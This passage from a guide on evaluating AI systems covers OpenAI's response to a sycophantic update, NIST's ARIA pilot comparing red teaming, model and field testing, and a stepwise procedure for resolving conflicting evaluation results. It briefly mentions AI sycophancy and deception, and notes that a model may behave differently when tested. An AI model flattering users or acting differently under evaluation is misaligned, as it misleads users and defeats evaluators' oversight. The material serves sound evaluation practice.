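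Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or people's judgement and an A/B test looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and planned a trial phase in which volunteers could give feedback. It had not announced this update in advance, so it said it would announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

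OpenAI wrote this account itself, in hindsight, and does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from this case how much weight such unease deserves. The case does suggest a third option besides launching and cancelling. The testers could have taken a few more days to write prompts in which a user is angry, deluded or plainly wrong, and then compared the two versions' replies.

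### NIST's pilot with three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried several kinds of test on the same applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of NIST's ARIA programme, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications planned meals, planned travel or gave information about television series without spoilers. Each type went through red teaming, *model testing* with prepared prompts, and *field testing* by people using it as they might in real life.

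*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed results for three of the applications. Experts labelled the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers also answered questionnaires. The researchers converted the labels and answers to a scale from 0 to 10, on which a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable.

| Kind of test | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
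|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Results from the three kinds of test did not agree well. Red teaming gave the highest risk for the travel planner, field testing for the television guide and model testing for the meal planner. The overall score is the highest of the three, so a different kind of test determined it for each application. If the researchers had used the average instead, the meal planner's score would have been 4.16. Each application used a different model for a different task, so comparisons between columns are not meaningful.

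The meal planner shows the largest disagreement. Experts rated its risk of not working as claimed at 9.00 in model testing and 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults the experts noticed, that the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. The high scores came from small samples.

The prompts give some support to the second and third explanations. NIST (2025) lists only eight for the meal planner, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Several are worded as replies, such as one that begins "Actually, this is what I meant". If the software sent each prompt as a new conversation, the application had no earlier message to refer to.

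Even within field testing, users and experts could disagree because they were answering different questions. Users of the television guide reported no risk from spoilers (0.0), while experts scored violations of its content rules at 3.26. The questionnaire asked users only whether the guide had revealed spoilers, but experts also counted withholding permitted information as a violation. In 111 of 741 cases annotated before calibration, the experts could not tell whether an application had broken its rules.

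The pilot is useful evidence that one kind of test cannot replace another, but the published scores include no measure of uncertainty. They were also not intended for release decisions. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme does not test for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes.

In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this type. A month earlier, it had released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a more general method for choosing and combining tests to suit an organisation's goals. A team that uses either one still has to decide what to do when the tests disagree.

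### Handling conflicting results

A bad rule for combining evidence can cause a system to ignore a correct warning. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a woman walking with a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never determined where she was going. The sensors gave conflicting evidence about what she was, but they had repeatedly detected something in the road, which was enough reason to slow down.

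Suppose an LLM judge passes 182 of the refund agent's 200 test runs (91%), but employees who read 50 real conversations from a limited release find only 36 of them correct (72%). The team could work through the conflict as follows:

1. Pause the release. Both results show that the agent makes mistakes, and customers can use the old version while the team finds out how many.
2. Confirm that both results concern the same version and the same definition of success. The employees may have counted a correct refund as a failure because it arrived late, while the judge's rubric ignored delays.
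3. Check whether chance could explain the gap. The 95% intervals are 86% to 94% for the judge and 58% to 83% for the employees, so it probably doesn't.
4. Ask whether each check could have detected the suspected failure. A good result from a check that could not detect it should carry no weight. One confirmed payment that broke the approval rule is a real failure, however many other runs were clean.
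5. Swap the checks, so that the judge scores the 50 real conversations and the employees score 50 of the test runs. If the judge also passes only about 72% of the real conversations, the test requests are probably too easy, or the model behaves differently when it is tested. If the judge passes about 90% of them, it is probably missing failures that the employees can recognise.
6. If the conflict remains, let the possible harm decide. Zhao lists three options for conflicting evidence: accept the worst result, give more weight to the more trusted source, or pass the question to a person. The worst result is the right choice for a failure the shop can never accept. Using it for everything would let one unreliable check block every release, so for smaller harms the risk's owner can weigh the sources and perhaps allow a limited release.
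7. Record the evidence that lost, the reason, and a result that would reverse the decision. For example, the shop might return to the old version if employees find fewer than 42 of the next 50 conversations correct. The team should also repair whichever check was wrong, or the same conflict will come back with the next release.
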